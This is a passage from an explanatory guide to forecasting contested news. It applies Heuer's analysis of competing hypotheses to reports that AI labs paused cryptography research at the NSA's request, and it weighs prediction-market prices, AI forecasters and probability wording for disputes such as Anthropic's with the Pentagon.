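In late November 2025 the Washington Post, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth had ordered the military to "kill everybody" aboard a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean, including people who had survived the first strike. Days later the New York Times, citing five, reported that Hegseth had never specified what should happen if a target survived a missile. The opinion column *Can we please stop it with the 'sources say' reporting?* in the Washington Examiner concluded that it was impossible to say which version was true.

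An account with five sources seems stronger than one with two, but both have to pass the earlier checks first, and they overlap more than a reader would expect from the headlines. Hegseth could have said "kill everybody" before the strike and given no instructions about survivors, and a commander could then have taken the order to include them. The remaining dispute is whether Hegseth meant to include survivors or said anything more about them.

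On that point, the number of sources matters much less than what each was in a position to hear. Suppose Hegseth did give a spoken order about survivors and few people heard it. Officials who saw only the written order would honestly say that he had never mentioned them. If each of the five would say this 80% of the time if there had been a spoken order and 95% of the time if there hadn't, each denial is evidence against the order with a ratio of 0.95/0.8, or 1.19. Even if the five are independent, their combined ratio is only 1.19⁵, or about 2.4. One person who reported hearing the order, with a ratio of 6 in its favour, would outweigh all of them. If instead the five had been present throughout and the Post's two had heard about the order second-hand, the five would easily outweigh the two.

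Newspaper readers don't know which of these is closer to the truth. The attributions gave the number of sources, which was the less useful fact.

Hegseth's response didn't help either, because he posted that the media had "fabricated" the story without saying which parts. The Examiner's columnist called this a nondenial. The same response would have been natural whether the Post was wrong about everything or only about the survivors. The columnist argues that newspapers should not print such claims without a document, a recording or an on-the-record comment from someone close to the events. That is a reasonable rule for editors, but forecasters usually can't wait for such evidence.

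### Heuer's procedure

When the accounts still conflict after these checks, the forecaster needs a way to compare whole explanations. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, described one in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought that analysts tend to settle on the explanation that looks likeliest and then notice mainly what supports it. Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, makes them set every piece of evidence against every rival explanation and reject the explanations that fit worst. It has eight steps:

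1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well the item fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword or add hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well, but keep a record of it.
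5. Work down each column and judge how likely each hypothesis is, trying to disprove it rather than prove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

The third step is the most important because it identifies which evidence can help distinguish between the hypotheses. Heuer compared evidence that can't to a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but not which illness it is. In the terms of the previous section, an item that fits every hypothesis equally has a likelihood ratio of 1. A hypothesis with a long list of supporting evidence can still be wrong, because the same evidence may support its rivals. In the fifth step, Heuer therefore gave more weight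 to the evidence against each hypothesis.

### Did the labs pause?

For the NSA's request, four hypotheses cover the possibilities on 6 December. They concern the three labs that Reuters named.

- **All paused:** the NSA asked for a halt, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped.
- **Some paused:** the NSA asked, and one or two of the three stopped.
- **Narrowed:** the NSA asked and none stopped, though they may have limited who could do the work.
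- **No firm request:** the NSA discussed its concerns but never asked for a halt, and anything the labs did was their own choice.

A lab counts as having paused if its researchers stopped using AI to look for weaknesses in widely used encryption, even if a small team working with the NSA carried on.

In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, as The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported on the 30th. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) adds that The Information had reviewed the message and that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know".

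On 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide for itself how such work is done and "who sees what when". Anthropic published its four papers on 30 November, in the middle of its reported standstill.

In the matrix, "strains" means that the item is somewhat surprising if the hypothesis is true, and "conflicts" means that it is very surprising.

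| Evidence | All paused | Some paused | Narrowed | No firm request | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times: the NSA asked two labs to halt | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Yes, against "no firm request" |
| Financial Times: RSA-2048 not broken | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Joint statement: restricted access, no pause announced | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Hardly |
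| Axios: labs asked, unclear if all paused | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strains | Weakly, against "no firm request" |
| Reuters: all three paused at the NSA's request | Fits | Strains | Conflicts | Conflicts | Yes, the most |
| Chen's message to OpenAI staff | Fits | Fits | Strains | Fits | Somewhat, against "narrowed" |
| Altman: the government's decision to make | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strains | Weakly, against "no firm request" |
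| Anthropic's papers of 30 November | Strains | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weakly, against "all paused" |

The joint statement seems to be the main evidence against a pause, but it could fit either account. The labs described restrictions and never mentioned stopping, but they also wrote that they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", so they would probably have left out a pause made at a secret agency's request. They endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which they might have done whether they were unhappy about a pause or had refused one.

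The Financial Times report is about how serious the findings were. It helps explain why the NSA was worried, but has no bearing on what the labs did next.

Chen's message is one of the few documents that a reporter had read. It shows that OpenAI gave an instruction to stop, but not that the NSA was behind it, since a worried executive could have written the same thing unprompted. It also doesn't prove that everyone obeyed, and "need-to-know" implies that some work was to continue.

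Reuters' report does the most to distinguish between the conflicting accounts, but it rests on two people. They said researchers were frustrated by the pause, and one warned that by some estimates China's models were only 90 days behind. People who want the NSA to drop its proposed rules have a reason to make the pause sound complete. Reuters also reported the two sources as saying that Google's work had "effectively" come to a standstill and that Anthropic was in a "holding pattern". Either phrase could describe a lab where a few people were still working.

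Counting each "strains" as 1 and each "conflicts" as 2 gives scores of 1 for "all paused", 1 for "some paused", 3 for "narrowed" and 6 for "no firm request". The last two accounts are therefore more doubtful, and the first two are tied. This scoring gives the Reuters report and the timing of Anthropic's papers equal weight, but the timing is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may have finished the research before October, or the NSA may not have minded the publication of theoretical work.

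### Putting probabilities on the hypotheses

To get probabilities, the forecaster needs starting estimates and numbers in place of the words in the matrix. Each number in the next table is how likely the evidence is under that hypothesis, relative to the hypothesis that makes it most likely. The numbers are illustrative judgements. The Times, Axios and Altman share one row because they may reflect the same few conversations, and the Reuters row covers only the claim that the labs had stopped.

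| | All paused | Some paused | Narrowed | No firm request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Reports of a request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Reuters: all three stopped | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chen's message | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic's papers | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 51% | 31% | 13% | 5% |

Multiplying down each column gives 14, 8.64, 3.6 and 1.44, and dividing each by their total of 27.68 gives the last row. Because the inputs are rough, a forecaster might round these to 50% for "all paused", 30% for "some paused", 15% for "narrowed" and 5% for "no firm request".

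Heuer's sixth step is to check how the conclusion changes if a key item is wrong. Without the Reuters report, "all paused" falls to 31%, level with "some paused" at 32%, and "narrowed" rises to 27%, so a reader who distrusts Reuters' two sources should not favour any of the three. A much more sceptical reader, who started with 80% on "no firm request" and split the rest evenly, would still end with 40% on "all paused" and 25% on "no firm request".

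The definition of "paused" matters about as much as the evidence. If a lab with a small team working with the NSA did not count as paused, much of the 50% would move to "narrowed", because the Times reported that the NSA's request allowed for such a team. Two forecasters could agree on every fact and still give "all paused" very different probabilities. A published question about the "pause" would need a resolution rule that settles whether a lab with such a team counts as paused.

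Several developments would change these numbers. If one of the three labs announced that it had resumed such work, that would confirm that it had stopped. A new attack on current encryption from any of them that was plainly based on work done in November would be strong evidence against "all paused". The NSA's proposed rules, if published, would probably show whether the agency thinks the labs are already complying. More articles based on the Reuters story shouldn't change the numbers.

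### Tests of the method

ACH is a standard part of intelligence training, but researchers have found little sign that it makes people more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or work without it on a problem with a known probabilistic answer, and had them write down their reasoning as they worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports a belief one already holds. The researchers also saw signs that it made judgements less consistent and more prone to error.

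Whitesmith (2019) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) protects people from confirmation bias and from giving too much weight to information because of when they received it. ACH had no statistically significant effect on either. The second bias matters when following a negotiation, because leaks arrive one at a time and the first vivid story tends to shape how people interpret the rest.

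*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and used it to estimate probabilities with analysts from the same cohort who had no ACH training and used whatever method they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more coherent.

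Both groups also gave probabilities that didn't add up, especially when the researchers split one possibility into parts. In the NSA case, someone might give 70% to "at least one lab paused" but, when asked separately, 50% to "all paused" and 35% to "some but not all paused", which add up to 85%.

The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and averaged the results across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. When the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, a simple version of the adjustment raises or lowers each probability by the same amount so that they total 100%. Here is how that would work for three forecasters judging the NSA's request.

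| Forecaster | All paused | Some paused | Narrowed | No firm request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, as stated | 60% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 140% |
| First, adjusted | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Second, as stated | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Second, adjusted | 35% | 35% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Third, as stated | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Average of adjusted figures | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 100% |

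Averaging helps because different people make different mistakes, and some of the mistakes cancel out. It does nothing about a mistake that everyone shares.

A later experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested ACH against a step-by-step use of Bayes' rule. Neither improved accuracy or helped people deal with evidence from overlapping sources, while adjusting and averaging again gave large gains. The calculation above, like Heuer's matrix, may therefore not improve accuracy in practice, because people can multiply likelihoods correctly but still choose bad values for them.

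Mandel worked on three of these four studies, so much of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators. The studies also used problems with known answers, which are tidier than a week of contradictory leaks, where much of the difficulty is working out what the hypotheses are. ACH may help more with identifying hypotheses than with the final estimate, though the experiments don't show this.

In the 2018 study, ACH users did better only at telling useful information from the rest, and a forecaster can still use the matrix for that. In the NSA case, it shows that the joint statement barely matters and that Reuters' two sources matter a great deal. For the probabilities, it's better to ask several people to write down their own numbers before they discuss the case, then adjust and average them. Three forecasters who read only the Reuters story will share whatever its two sources got wrong,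 so one should start from the labs' statements and another from Chen's message.

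## Prediction markets, forecasting crowds and AI forecasters on such disputes

After weighing the leaks and writing down a probability, a forecaster can compare it with a market price, the median on a forecasting platform or an AI system's forecast. If the two differ, one of them probably leaves something out. It makes sense to defer to the outside number when many people have traded real money on exactly the same question, but not when hardly anyone has traded, the contract covers something slightly different, or the forecaster can name a fact that traders seem to have missed. Disputes between governments and AI labs attract little betting money, so their market prices usually deserve less deference than those for a presidential election.

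### How well prices match outcomes

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Le estimates that Kalshi's political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time. Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges, while sports and cryptocurrency prices were roughly right in the last day or two before a contract closed.

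Le measures the distortion with a slope, b. If a market has no general lean towards "yes" or "no", the corrected odds are the market's odds raised to the power b. Kalshi's political contracts had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before closing. At that slope, a price of 70 cents, or odds of 2.33 (0.7/0.3), gives corrected odds of 4.7 (2.33 to the power 1.83), a probability of about 83%. Polymarket's political contracts had an average slope of 1.45.

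This correction doesn't suit every political price. In mid-May 2026, a contract on a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon by 30 June traded at 23 cents. A slope of 1.45 turns that into 15%. But Le's slopes for contracts about the Trump administration, the closest group to this dispute, ran from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. Those slopes give probabilities from 34% to 12%, so a forecaster can't be sure whether to adjust the price up or down.

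*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) concludes that people trading for profit set the price, contrary to the common worry that prices reflect bettors' politics. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male and half were under 30. But those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

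They also found that four betting markets without tight limits on stakes had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 on the national race, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. This comparison covers one race with one outcome, and the models scored near 0.25 because they stayed near 50%. But the markets also did better on the state and Senate races. The exception was a set of 24 House contracts that Kalshi opened six days before the election, where it scored 0.241 against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model. Those contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, and contracts on Anthropic's disputes have been about as small.

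Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, studied 679 of Polymarket's largest contracts. A week before resolution, 89% of the busiest quarter were priced within 25 points of the outcome, compared with 71% of the rest. They call contracts within that range well calibrated, but the measure favors confident prices, so a price of 67% on Trump in 2024 counts as a miss even though he won. Even the less busy contracts averaged almost $6 million in volume, so the study is of little use for judging a contract with $28,000 in volume.

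A thinly traded market can still have an accurate price. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found smaller forecasting errors in markets with a wider gap between the best offers to buy and sell. They suggest that niche markets attract specialists instead of casual bettors. A contract on an appeals court ruling could be such a market if lawyers trade it, and recent trades often give a rough idea of whether they do.

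### Whether and when

Lab disputes rarely end on a scheduled date, and prediction-market prices are much worse at forecasting unscheduled events. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) used Polymarket trades up to September 2026 to examine 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first news report, the main contract was priced at 50% or more for only 56% of them, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The median price a day ahead was 76% for sanctions and diplomatic measures, but 32% for military strikes.

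These figures show that an event can happen the day after the market gave it a low price. They do not prove that the prices were wrong, because some events priced at 32% should happen and the sample contains only events that did.

Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines, which Fan and colleagues call a deadline ladder. The price for the last deadline gives traders' estimate of the chance that the event happens within the period. Dividing the price for an earlier deadline by the price for the last one gives their estimate of the chance that the event, if it happens within the period, happens by the earlier deadline. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that date traded at 20 cents and the one for a strike by 31 December at 75 cents. Traders therefore thought a strike by the end of the year was likely, but that if one happened,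 there was only a 27% chance it would come by the end of February.

Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. When the prices across all deadlines together implied at least a 50% chance that an event would happen within seven days, it happened 44.5% of the time. When a single contract implied the same chance, the event happened only 24.1% of the time, although this method caught more of the events. If a contract on a lab dispute has several deadlines, it's worth reading the prices for all of them.

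### The market on an Anthropic–Pentagon deal

Polymarket ran contracts on whether Anthropic and the Pentagon would make a deal by 30 April, 31 May and 30 June. On 22 April, the June contract was at 51%. White House officials had met Amodei five days earlier, in talks that Anthropic called productive. By 18 May the price was 23 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by June 30?*, and by about 12 June people were buying "yes" at 10 to 15 cents. Nobody announced an agreement by the deadline, so the contract should have paid "no" under its rule.

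The 51% scores 0.26 and the 23% scores 0.05. The April price was far too high in hindsight, but there was also reason to doubt it at the time. The contract required an agreement that would let Defense Department employees use Anthropic's models. The good news had come from the White House, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation two weeks before. But a president can overrule a department, so a forecaster had reason to go well below 51%, though not close to zero.

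Orrery's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by May 31?* has the May contract at 14 cents on 18 May. At a constant daily chance, the 23% probability of a deal by 30 June corresponds to only about 8% by 31 May. The prices therefore implied that a deal was about three times as likely on any remaining day in May as on any day in June. No known event explains this difference. A simpler explanation is that nobody had corrected the price, since the May contract had not traded in the previous 24 hours and $6.33 had changed hands on the June one.

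Polymarket Explorer's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by June 30* lists the trades behind the June price. The contract had drawn $28,000 in total from 246 traders. Its 25 latest trades, made over about three days, totaled roughly $224, and the largest was $51. On 18 May the best offers to buy and to sell were 5 cents apart, so two people could have accurately quoted prices that differed by 5 points.

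Under the rule for these contracts, any commercial agreement that let Defense Department employees use Anthropic's models counted, even one with a wider part of the government. Continued use without such an agreement did not count, nor did a court victory alone. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly already using Mythos. If a licence for that use had become public before the deadline, holders of "yes" would have had a strong claim, even though Hegseth and Amodei had not reconciled.

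### Manifold's court markets

In early March, play-money traders on Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* gave a 76% chance of an injunction against the designation. Judge Lin granted one on 26 March, so their forecast has a Brier score of 0.06, close to the score for the 83% forecast in the 12 March simulation.

Another answer in the same market, that the injunction would be granted and then survive six months without another court blocking it, stood at 54%. But answers were due to resolve on 1 July unless stated otherwise, and an injunction granted in March could not be six months old by then, so the price partly reflected traders' guesses about what the market's creator would do.

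Traders also argued over an answer on whether the Pentagon "declares" Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the creator had resolved after Hegseth's post. One objected that Hegseth had only told his department to make the designation, and put the chance that it would never happen at about 15%. The Pentagon made the designation days later. A separate answer on whether it would be "officially issued" had stricter rules and stood at 95% in early March. It was still open in April because the creator had not seen any of the documents Manifold's rule required. By then a court had suspended the designation.

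In early May, Manifold showed a 55% chance that the D.C. Circuit would rule in Anthropic's favour by 31 August. That figure deserved almost no weight, because only nine people had traded. An automated account commented that 55% was "basically my open", meaning roughly the probability at which it had started the market.

Another automated account had bet a small amount on "no". It noted that the court typically takes about five months from argument to decision and would hear this case on 19 May. The account put the chance of a ruling by the deadline at about 30% and Anthropic's chance of winning such a ruling at 30% to 40%, which it combined into a roughly 10% to 15% chance that Anthropic would win by the deadline. The court ruled against Anthropic a little over four months after the hearing, past the deadline, so this forecast was much better than the market price.

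### The 28% chance that the designation would stick

In early March, the blog post *Mantic Monday*, on Astral Codex Ten, cited a market price that implied a 28% chance of the designation sticking. The post predicted that courts would side with Anthropic because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months and had signed a contract with OpenAI that the post described as similar.

Whether 28% was a good price depends on what "sticks" means, since Lin struck down one designation and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other. Someone asking whether the Pentagon would still be treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk at the end of the year should have put the chance higher. But in early March Anthropic had not yet sued, and few people could have known that the dispute would involve two designations and two courts.

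The blog used other market prices to judge how much the designation would hurt the company. The chance traders gave Anthropic of reaching a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% after Hegseth's post, then recovered to 83%. Traders were right to keep the odds high, since the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day as a public company in November, according to the Associated Press.

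| Contract | Date | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction against the designation (Manifold) | Early March | 76% | Granted on 26 March |
| Designation sticks (price cited by Astral Codex Ten) | Early March | 28% | One designation struck down, one upheld |
| Deal by 30 April (Polymarket) | 12 March | 14% | No deal |
| Deal by 30 June (Polymarket) | 22 April | 51% | No deal |
| Deal by 30 June (Polymarket) | 18 May | 23% | No deal |
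| D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic by 31 August (Manifold) | Early May | 55% | No ruling by the deadline |

Prices mostly overestimated Anthropic's chances of a deal or a court victory, except on Lin's injunction. Six prices from one dispute can't establish a general bias. But people who follow AI closely enough to trade these contracts may also be more likely to sympathise with the lab, so the next dispute is worth checking for the same bias.

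### TikTok and OpenAI

Two contracts on the same dispute can have different outcomes, as happened with TikTok. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the US business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban on the app. According to Mancino and colleagues, a contract on a ban traded at 62 cents a week before it paid out. The app went dark for less than a day. President Trump then postponed enforcement five times, and a joint venture took over the US business in January 2026. A bet on a ban therefore won even though Americans went on using TikTok almost without interruption, and a bet on a sale by any earlier deadline lost.

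The president kept moving the deadline for a sale because he had little to lose by doing so. Hegseth's deadline of 27 February held. He had publicly staked his reputation on it and had a penalty ready that he could impose without anyone else's consent. Before giving a deadline much weight, a forecaster should check who can extend it and what they would lose by doing so.

Corporate disputes can reverse even faster. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The next day, reporters learned that the board was discussing his return. Late on the 19th the talks failed, the board named Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman. By the 22nd OpenAI had announced that Altman would return.

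Anyone who sold a contract on Altman's return when OpenAI's board appointed Shear would have sold at the worst time. The best evidence that day was a public letter in which more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The appointment was formal and looked final, but the board couldn't make it work without the staff. A government that can punish a lab but still needs its product is in a similar position.

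### Reading a probability from a merger

When a company has agreed to a takeover at a fixed price, its shares contain a forecast of whether the deal will close. Suppose the buyer offers 100 a share, the shares trade at 88, and they would fall to 70 if the deal failed. If p is the chance of closing, the fair price today is 100p + 70(1 − p). Setting that equal to 88 gives

p = (88 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 60%.

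The offer and the current price are public, but the fallback price is a guess, and the estimated chance that the deal closes is sensitive to it. The chance is 52% with a fallback of 75 and 70% with a fallback of 60. If the deal would take six months and investors could earn 2.5% elsewhere in that time, 88 today is worth 90.2 at closing. With a fallback of 70, that raises the chance from 60% to 67%.

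Estimating a contested merger's chance of closing from the target's share price can produce large errors, because the estimate depends on what the shares would be worth if the deal failed. Microsoft offered $95 a share for the games company Activision Blizzard. When the British competition regulator blocked the deal in April 2023, the shares fell to about $77. If they would have fallen to their pre-bid price of about $65 without a deal, that implies a 40% chance of closing. But the company's business had improved since the bid, and assuming a price of $75 instead implies a 10% chance. The deal closed that October, after Microsoft changed its terms to satisfy the regulator.

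In January 2025 President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's $55-a-share purchase of U.S. Steel, and the shares closed at about $30. Assuming the shares would be worth $23 without a deal, roughly their price before any bidder appeared, the closing price implied a 22% chance that the purchase would go through, but assuming they would be worth $30, it implied no chance. The deal closed in June at the full price, after a new president approved it with conditions.

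Before a judge blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines in January 2024, Spirit traded at about $15 a share, and its shareholders were still due to receive a little over $30 a share if the deal closed. After the ruling, the price fell to about $8. If that was the value of a share without the deal, the earlier price implies that investors gave the deal about a 30% chance. But nobody knew the $8 figure before the ruling, so this probability is easier to estimate afterwards than it was at the time.

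This method rarely works for a dispute over a contract or a ban. Anthropic now has a share price, but there is no fixed offer to compare it with. FutureSearch, citing Anthropic's prospectus, notes that government contracts bring in less than 2% of the company's revenue. A complete break or reconciliation with the Pentagon might move the shares less than an ordinary week's trading. The formula would be useful if a government tried to block a lab's merger or force its sale.

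### Insiders, and prices that repeat the leak

A few dozen people may know how talks between a lab and a government are going, and some of them could trade. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million from bets on the strike on Iran, placed in the hours before it and mostly on its exact date. US law forbids federal employees from trading such contracts on inside information, but traders on Polymarket can use accounts that don't show their names.

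Across the geopolitical contracts, adding recent purchases by new, large or previously successful accounts to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days. Prices already reflected whatever those accounts knew, so treating their trades as a leak did not help.

Insiders may not trade at all in a thin market. In June the contract on an Anthropic–Pentagon deal had only about $3,000 of liquidity, so someone who knew that a deal was coming could have made a few thousand dollars at most, while risking their career. A flat price was therefore weak evidence that nothing was happening. It would have been stronger evidence if the contract had been as large as the one on Iran.

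A price that merely repeats a news story can mislead a forecaster into counting the story twice. Suppose a contract trades at 30%, a newspaper reports that a deal is close, and the price rises to 50%. A forecaster who gives the story a likelihood ratio of 4 gets 80% by applying it to the new price, but 63% by applying it to the old one. The price change implies a ratof only 2.3, since the odds went from 0.43 to 1. The forecaster therefore gives the story more weight than the traders did, and can look for the reason, such as a second approval that the deal still needs.

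Saving the market price each day helps, because nobody can tell how much of the current price comes from a story without knowing the price before it.

### When the wrong answer wins

The payout on a prediction market contract depends on who decides the outcome. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result and anyone can dispute it. Holders of a digital token called UMA settle disputes by vote, so voters may have bet on the outcome they are deciding.

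In March 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's minerals deal before April, and users traded about $7 million on it. The two countries had not signed anything, but the contract resolved "yes" after one large holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, from three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused to refund them. Ukraine and the US signed the deal on 30 April, a month after the contract's deadline.

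The possibility of a wrong resolution affects prices even before any dispute. Suppose the true chance of a deal is 5%, and voters have a 5% chance of getting the result wrong either way. A "yes" share is then worth 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 cents, almost double the true chance. For an event with a 50% chance, the same risk does not change the price. A low price on a vaguely worded contract should therefore be read as implying an even lower probability.

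Disputes between governments and AI labs produce many inconclusive steps that could set off this kind of argument, such as a framework agreement or a post on X announcing an unsigned deal. Accrue's contract on the removal of Anthropic's designation doesn't specify which of the two designations it means. By July it had drawn $14,000, and on the day of one snapshot $1 changed hands. With so little money at stake, few traders had reason to press for a clearer rule.

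### The intelligence agencies' internal market

US intelligence agencies have run their own prediction market, in which cleared staff trade on classified questions. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found that its forecasts were more accurate than those in the agencies' written reports on the same questions. The reports seldom gave probabilities, so five analysts who had not worked on them read each one and estimated the probability it implied.

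David Mandel's 2019 reply, *Too soon to tell*, examined the five readers' own forecasts, which they had made individually. These were as accurate as the market, and became slightly more accurate after the readers saw the reports. The probabilities that the readers attributed to the reports closely tracked their own opinions, so the comparison may have measured how people read vague prose more than how good the reports were.

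Mandel's objection is convincing, and it leaves open whether the market was more accurate than the reports. It also applies to anyone who turns a newspaper's "close to a deal" into a number. A reader who already expects a deal might take the phrase to mean 80%, and a sceptic 40%. Readers who write down their own estimate before reading the story can at least compare it with the number they take from the report.

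The result also suggests that a few well-informed people can match a market, at least on questions that suit them. In a lab dispute, three colleagues who have read the statute and the court docket might do better than 246 traders placing bets of a few dollars. But on whether Anthropic would still be designated on 1 May, the Metaculus community's 50% was closer to the truth than the simulation's 43%.

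### AI forecasters

*Save 2050* (2026) estimates that in late 2026 the best AI systems probably forecast better than the public and about as well as active human forecasters, but not as well as the best professional teams. It adds that current trends would bring AI level with the top humans within one or two years. The assessment relies on other people's measurements, and *Save 2050* proposes a worldwide prediction system that would depend on AI forecasts, which creates an incentive for optimism.

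Alur and colleagues (2025) built the AIA Forecaster, a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts for each question. It matched highly skilled human forecasters on a standard benchmark but did worse than market prices on questions from heavily traded markets. An average of its forecasts and the prices did better than the prices alone, so the system had information that the traders lacked. Models have improved a great deal since then, and market prices may no longer be more accurate than AI forecasts.

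Without access to news, models do much worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the roughly 0.216 they would have scored by giving every question the overall rate of "yes" answers. Newer or more expensive Claude versions did no better than older ones. The models are now old, and the study did not compare them with market prices or human forecasters, but the results are a good reason not to ask a chatbot for a probability with its search tool switched off.

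Working from sources, FutureSearch's system gave an 11% chance that Anthropic's designation would be lifted. It analyzed the two designations separately and identified the slow court calendar as the main obstacle to a "yes". Readers can check this reasoning, which they can't do with a market price, and checking is necessary because the forecast seems to have mixed up two appeals.

AI forecasts of these disputes have two further problems. First, if several systems read the same Axios story or the same market price, their agreement is little more informative than a single forecast. Second, some of the models are made by companies with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one side in the Pentagon dispute, and OpenAI is a competitor that took over some of the work. Evidence on whether this biases the models' forecasts seems to be lacking. Asking models from several developers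 is easy, and a large gap between their forecasts would be a reason to examine their arguments before averaging.

### How far to move towards an outside number

A forecaster who disagrees with a market price can combine the two estimates by averaging their log odds, weighting the price by how reliable they think it is. Suppose that on 22 April a forecaster had put the chance of an Anthropic–Pentagon deal by 30 June at 15%, because the Pentagon had shown no sign of changing its mind, while the contract stood at 51%. Equal weights give 30%. A one-quarter weight on the price gives 22%, which is easier to defend because the market is so small.

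A forecaster might give the price 80% or 90% of the weight if the contract has millions of dollars behind it and a clear resolution rule. They would then need a specific reason to move away from the price, and a fact that has been widely reported for a week is unlikely to be one. In a small market, the price may not reflect even public facts. Manifold's 55%, for example, did not account for the D.C. Circuit's usual pace.

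On 12 June, a forecaster who put the probability at 8% had no real disagreement with a contract trading between 10 and 15 cents. The bid-ask spread, the chance of a wrong resolution and the inconvenience of tying up money for three weeks to earn a few dollars could account for the whole difference.

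## Stating, updating and scoring the forecast

A forecaster who has weighed the leaks and checked the market often has to report the result to someone else, such as a contractor deciding whether to stop using Claude. That person needs a probability with a deadline, the evidence behind it, some idea of how solid that evidence is, and the events that would change the estimate. Many writers replace the probability with a word such as "likely", which means very different things to different readers.

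### Probability words

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department planner asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%. The planner was startled because he and his staff had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

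Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposes a chart that ties five phrases to numbers. Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision, and he dropped the idea of printing it in every estimate.

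Directive 203, which ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed in April 2026, has a similar scale. Analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of its two sets of terms. The table shows the more familiar set and gives Kent's "give or take" figures as ranges.

| Kent's phrase | Range | Directive 203's phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
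| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

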